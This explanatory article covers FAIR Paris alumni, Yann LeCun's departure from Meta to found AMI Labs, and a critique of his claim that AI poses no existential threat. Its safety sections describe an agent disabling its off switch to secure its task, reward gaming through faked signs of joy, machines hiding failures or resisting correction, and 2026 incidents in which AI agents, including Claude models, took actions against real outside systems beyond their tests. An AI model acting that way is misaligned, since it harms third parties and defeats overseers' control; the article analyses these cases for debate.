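That is hard to believe. If Facebook reached its 2018 target of 60 research staff in Paris, a total of 59 researchers and engineers since 2015 would mean almost nobody had left. Asterès probably missed some former staff, since current staff would notice a colleague missing from the list but might not remember someone who had left years before. The figures for doctoral students are more reliable because universities keep public records of theses, though Asterès did not use those records.

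### Kyutai and Nabla

Kyutai is a non-profit laboratory in Paris that opened in November 2023 with about 300 million euros, mainly from the French businessmen Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Three of Kyutai's six founders were former members of FAIR Paris, according to Asterès. Kyutai publishes its research and models, much as FAIR did in its early years, but has no parent company that needs products from it.

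A former engineering manager at FAIR Paris co-founded Nabla in 2018. Its software reduces the time doctors spend on paperwork. The chief executive of LeCun's own company later came from Nabla.

### LeCun's exit from Meta

LeCun stayed at Meta much longer than most of the LLaMA team but lost influence in 2025. In April Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, announced that she was leaving and named no successor, according to Fortune (2025). In May Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, divided the work on generative AI between a product team and a team for Llama and other underlying technology, as Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports.

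That arrangement lasted only weeks. In June Meta invested 14.3 billion dollars in Scale AI and put the 28-year-old Wang in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Cox, now reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025). FAIR became part of Wang's organisation, alongside the product teams and TBD Lab, a small group that builds Meta's most advanced models.

In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI unit, leaving just under 3,000. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, while TBD Lab lost nobody and kept hiring, according to Particle.news' *Meta Cuts About 600 Roles in AI Unit to Speed Decision-Making*. The same month, The Information reported that FAIR's researchers needed an extra review before publishing, and that LeCun had considered resigning as chief scientist. The review weakened the freedom to publish, one of FAIR's main attractions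 for academics.

LeCun told staff on 19 November that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reports that, in his public announcement, he called FAIR's impact "spectacular" and its creation his proudest non-technical achievement. He was blunter once he was leaving. When asked about Wang, he said, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do", according to The Decoder. He also predicted that more people would leave.

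Meta made the cuts to work faster, reasoning that with fewer people, decisions would need less discussion and each person would have more responsibility. It encouraged those affected to apply for other jobs in the company and expected many to find one. The wider change also had a commercial reason, because after Llama 4 Zuckerberg wanted to put better language models into products quickly. LeCun had argued publicly for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Meta was spending billions on them, so it had little reason to let him set its direction. Staying would have meant taking direction from Wang, which LeCun had little reason to do.

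### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), has its headquarters in Paris and smaller offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. It builds world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change. LeCun is executive chairman and has kept his professorship in New York. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who worked at FAIR before co-founding Nabla.

Several other senior people came from Meta. Laurent Solly, who as head of Facebook France had fought to bring the laboratory to Paris, became chief operating officer. Michael Rabbat, who leads the work on world models, and Pascale Fung, who leads research and innovation, had both been at FAIR. The chief scientist, Saining Xie, had also been there earlier in his career.

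In March 2026 AMI Labs announced that it had raised 1.03 billion dollars at a valuation of 3.5 billion before the new money. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment firm led the round together, and Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture fund and Bpifrance also took part. Mistral had raised about a tenth as much in its first round and released a model within five months of its founding. LeBrun warned that AMI Labs would start with fundamental research and could not release a product in a few months, as an ordinary start-up might. Its investors were therefore paying mainly for LeCun's reputation and the team he had assembled.

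Nabla was the first partner the company named, and is due to get early access to its models for use in health care. LeCun said Meta would also be a partner, although the two sides were still settling the details when he announced his departure.

### Meta's remaining staff in France

La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026) reported on 4 November that Meta was completing a plan for about 100 of its 300 employees in France to leave. Thobel's *Meta France* (2026) places the jobs in Paris. The plan uses a *rupture conventionnelle collective*, a French procedure for voluntary departures that requires an agreement with staff representatives and approval from the labour authorities.

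*Meta also invites employees to resign* (Williams, 2026) describes the terms as generous. Volunteers would get 2.15 months' salary for each year of service, up to ten months of leave at 80 per cent of gross pay while they look for work, and money for retraining or starting a business. The plan makes more sense as part of the worldwide reorganisation that began in April, when Meta announced that it would cut 10 per cent of its staff, than as a response to the cost of AI, which is Williams's explanation. Meta expects to spend 135 to 145 billion dollars on capital investment in 2026, most of it on AI. Even if the 100 employees cost 300,000 euros a year each, their departure would save about 30 million euros, or roughly 0.02 per cent of that investment.

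It is unclear whether the plan covers the laboratory. Meta has exempted its AI research teams in Paris before, when it announced 94 job cuts among its 358 employees in France in January 2024, according to Eurofound, the European Union agency that tracks such plans. An exemption would be harder this time. Asterès's figures suggest that the laboratory had up to about 80 people in the spring of 2025, including students. If it is still that large and Meta exempts it, almost half of the other employees in France would have to volunteer to leave.

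Meta was still recruiting for the laboratory in the summer. Its *Research Scientist, FAIR SGT* (2026), a job advertisement from 26 August, offered a permanent post in Paris studying how language models can learn from less data and keep learning after training. The job also involved contributing to Meta's products.

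## LeCun's argument that AI does not threaten human survival

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about the recent cases in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

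LeCun argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that machines of his own design would be safe, that the recent incidents resulted from bad engineering, and that the greater danger is a few firms controlling AI. If he is right about language models, today's systems can do only limited harm, but if he is wrong, his argument depends much more on the other claims.

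### Can language models reach human-level intelligence?

LeCun supports his first claim with arithmetic, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). The largest language models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, almost all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes per token, he puts this at roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

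The number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision is almost identical to the next, and children born blind grow up as intelligent as sighted children. LeCun has replied that repetition helps, because a network learns how the world works from the parts of its input that predict one another. That is a good reason to train on video, but it does not show where text-trained models will stop improving. Leading models also no longer learn from text alone, since they train on images and practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

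LeCun's alternative is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Suppose a network receives video of a car approaching a junction and has to predict the next second. To predict every pixel, it would have to predict the movement of every leaf on the trees. A JEPA instead turns the present and future frames into vectors and predicts the second vector from the first. The vectors can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the car. As with DINO, training has to stop the network from producing the same vector for every input, and here a loss term does this by keeping the vectors spread out. If the predictor also receives an action, such as braking, it becomes a world model, and a system can use it to compare the predicted results of different actions before taking one.

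Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of V-JEPA 2, a model from June 2025. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects to match a picture of the goal, although it had no data from either laboratory.

That is very little robot data, which supports LeCun's view that a machine can learn something useful about acting in the world by watching it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he contrasts language models, which handle symbols well and pass exams, with children and animals, which understand the physical world. But language models are also used in robotics. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), trained on text and images, also produced robot movements, and Google has since built robot controllers on its Gemini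 models. Success with robots would therefore not show that JEPA is the only way forward.

### The study with Balestriero

LeCun's most recent evidence concerns how efficiently networks learn. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) tested which kind of training makes a text network represent the world the same way a vision network does.

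Researchers trained a JEPA with 109 million parameters on texts describing 940 million web images. The network received different descriptions of one image, such as "a dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea", and learned to give them similar vectors. Only the scene stayed the same, so the network learned to ignore the wording. The researchers trained an identical network on the same texts to predict the next token, and another to match two damaged copies of one text.

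They then took 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to DINOv2, FAIR's vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the text network. The score is the share that the two lists have in common, which would be about 1 per cent by chance.

| Text network | Parameters | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different descriptions of one image | 109 million | 18.4% |
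| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 11.1% |
| JEPA, damaged copies of one text | 109 million | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 15.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 15.1% |

A JEPA trained on 21.6 million samples scored almost as well as the next-token network did after 900 million, about 42 times as many. Balestriero and LeCun also proved that, under ideal conditions, separate networks for images and text learn the same arrangement of points, apart from a rotation. Lample and Conneau had relied on a similar regularity at FAIR Paris to match English words with French ones.

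The comparison with the large language models is less fair than it looks. An image-captioning program wrote two of the three texts for each image, so the JEPA learned indirectly from a system that had processed the images. In a smaller test without the program's captions, the overlap fell from 10.7 to 6.0 per cent. The results also varied between training runs. A fourth run of the large JEPA, with one setting changed, scored 12.1 per cent, though the average of all four was 16.8. The comparison between the three small networks is more convincing because they all used the same texts.

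Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM*, presented the study as a claim that a small model can form a better image of the world than a language model 660 times larger, and quoted an admirer who declared that LeCun had been right. The study shows something narrower, that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to reach agreement with a vision model. Such agreement is different from the ability to reason, write or plan, and the mathematical analysis does not cover world models that take actions into account. The result does not mean that next-token prediction cannot lead to human-level intelligence.

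### New mathematics from AI

French Tech Journal reported that at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, LeCun compared language models to the printing press, saying they spread knowledge rather than create it, and predicted that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year". By the autumn, AI had created a great deal of new mathematics.

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions in 63 per cent of cases and solutions to special cases in another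 27 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly doing more than finding exceptions to other people's conjectures.

Later that month OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how strongly waves can focus. People had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The AI proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle in every direction. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, explains that the main step was constructing a new differential equation. OpenAI had a computer-checked version of the proof the next day.

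These proofs were not in the training data, so LeCun's comparison with the printing press fails, at least for mathematics. IT之家 links his position to a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who wrote that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. Inventing a new equation to solve a 35-year-old problem looks like such a leap.

LeCun can still argue that mathematics is an unusually good subject for language models. It consists of symbols, and a computer can check the answers, so a model can practise without interacting with the physical world. He accepts that language models are already superhuman at translation and some programming. But a system could be dangerous without matching people at everything. Attacks on computer networks, for example, also consist of symbols, and an attacker can see at once whether they work.

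### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive and dominate. Evolution gave humans that drive because their ancestors competed for food, mates and status. Machines have no such history, so LeCun sees no reason for them to want power unless someone builds that wish into them.

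The usual reply is that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch off an AI agent before it finishes a job. If nothing else can go wrong, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent. An agent that ranks plans only by their chance of success will therefore disable the switch, whatever the job is.

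LeCun answered this argument in a public online debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019. He wrote that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that people could add more safeguards when they noticed bad behaviour. He thus accepted that a machine with the wrong goal can be dangerous even if it has no drive to dominate, so his case depends on whether engineers can write the right goals and safeguards.

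### Is objective-driven AI safe by design?

LeCun told a Paris conference in February 2025 that AI should be "controllable and safe by design", according to Language Log. He contrasted this with language models, whose developers rely on fine-tuning (further training on examples of good behaviour). Fine-tuning can fail when a user writes something unlike those examples.

His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a machine that plans with a world model. Let s₀ be the present situation and a₁ to aₙ a series of possible actions. The world model P predicts each new situation from the previous one and the next action, so that sₜ = P(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The machine searches for the actions with the lowest total cost:

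[C(s₁) + G(s₁)] + [C(s₂) + G(s₂)] + … + [C(sₙ) + G(sₙ)]

C measures how far each predicted situation is from completing the task. G is the guardrail cost, which penalises forbidden effects such as injuring someone. Training cannot change the fixed costs, which LeCun calls "intrinsic" in the paper; he adopted the word "guardrail" later. The design has an advantage over fine-tuning because the machine checks every plan against the guardrails before acting, and a cleverly worded request cannot remove them.

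However, the guardrails apply only to situations the system predicts. Suppose a hospital robot delivering medicine has a task cost of one point per minute and a guardrail cost of 100 points multiplied by the probability of hitting a patient. The short route is risky, but the robot's world model underestimates the danger.

| Route | Minutes | Actual risk | Actual cost | Predicted risk | Predicted cost |
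|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 10% | 12 | 1% | 3 |
| Long | 5 | 0% | 5 | 0% | 5 |

The robot would take the long route if its predictions were correct, but the faulty predictions lead it to take the short one, even though the guardrail works as intended. A penalty of 1,000 points would correct this choice, but no penalty helps if the model predicts no risk, and very large penalties could stop the robot from doing anything. Searching through more plans can make the problem worse, because the search favours plans whose dangers the model fails to predict.

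Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2023. Even with perfect predictions, someone has to choose the machine's objectives, and he argued that LeCun's paper leaves this problem unsolved. Nobody knows how to write human goodwill as a formula. To encourage empathy, LeCun suggested rewarding a machine for perceiving joy in the people around it, but a powerful machine could earn that reward by producing the outward signs of joy, whatever people really wanted.

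LeCun answers that engineers will improve guardrails gradually, as they made jet engines reliable over decades of testing. This argument is reasonable for a hospital robot, because people can see a failure and correct it. It is much weaker for a machine that could hide its failures or resist correction, which is the case that worries Byrnes and others. V-JEPA 2 does not settle the matter either, because moving objects with a robot arm tests prediction and planning and provides little evidence about guardrails.

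### Were the recent incidents just bad engineering?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked them to do, but their sandboxes, the isolated computer environments meant to keep programs from affecting anything outside, "were leaky and horribly designed".

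Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) supports part of this explanation. In four security tests, Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Better engineering would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

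Anthropic nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

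In a separate case, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, so a leaky sandbox cannot explain what happened. They asked the model to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers contributed by switching off the safeguards that normally limit hacking, but the task did not call for actions outside the test, and in most runs the model took none.

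LeCun's explanation also conflicts with his own criticism of language models. If fine-tuning cannot make them reliably safe, their misbehaviour comes partly from the models themselves. He also thinks that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which makes them less likely to prevent the incidents he calls preventable.

### Is control by a few firms the greater danger?

LeCun expects AI assistants to supply most of the information people receive. Every model has biases, as every newspaper does, so he wants people to be able to choose among many assistants built on open models. French Tech Journal reported that at VivaTech he criticized "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in the idea that only a few can control AI. He is promoting Project Tapestry, a plan for institutions in different countries to train a shared open model without handing over their data.

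He also accused Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal, and compared people who would block the technology to the authorities that resisted the printing press. But the main AI law that Anthropic supported in 2025, California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and does not ban open weights.

Bengio agrees that concentrated power is dangerous but does not accept open release of the most capable models as the remedy. In essays from 2023, he argued that if a model could help cause a catastrophe, a single malicious user would be enough. Once a model's weights are public, as LLaMA's became, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. He proposed spreading control among public and non-profit laboratories under democratic supervision to avoid both private monopoly and unrestricted access.

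LeCun replies that defenders will have AI too. He pointed out at VivaTech that email brought spam and scams, and people dealt with them. Spam was manageable because each message did little damage and filters could improve after every failure. An engineered disease might spread faster than anyone could produce a vaccine, even if both sides had equally good AI. LeCun has a strong case for open models whose worst misuse is tolerable, but it does not extend to every future model.

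### LeCun's influence in France

LeCun's first prominent public role in France was at the Collège de France, a Paris institution whose lectures are free and open to everyone. He held its annual chair in computer science for 2015–2016, just after FAIR Paris opened. The position gave him a wide audience for his lectures on deep learning but no say in policy.

In September 2023, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne appointed LeCun to a new commission on AI, alongside Arthur Mensch of Mistral, academics and other people from industry. In its March 2024 report, the commission asked for about 5 billion euros a year for five years, supported open models and warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism. LeCun contributed directly to this advice, but he was one of 15 members, and several others had their own reasons to favour investment and openness.

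There is less evidence that LeCun influenced the Paris summit of February 2025. Britain had begun the series in 2023 as a summit on AI safety. France called its own the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and practical uses, which suited LeCun's views. Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the commission, organised it for President Emmanuel Macron, so some of the commission's thinking probably carried over. A photograph in Constantin (2026), *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, shows LeCun at a scientific conference at École polytechnique that month, where he used his talk to promote his research programme, Advanced Machine Intelligence. Macron already wanted to attract investment and support French companies such as Mistral, and did not need LeCun to persuade him.

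LeCun now has a financial interest in the argument, because AMI Labs, the company he founded, is worth more if investors believe that language models have reached a dead end. The October study lists AMI Labs as an affiliation for both of its authors. LeCun held similar views before he founded the company, but at the time he worked for Meta, which benefited from open models.

The firms he criticises also have commercial interests, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell language models and strict rules could hold back their open competitors. LeCun called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded" and accused many people in AI safety of having "an agenda to push". Yet he also told Forlini that warning people that AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which makes profit a poor explanation for the warnings. Profit is an even weaker explanation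 for the warnings from Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Bengio, who works at a university and a non-profit laboratory.
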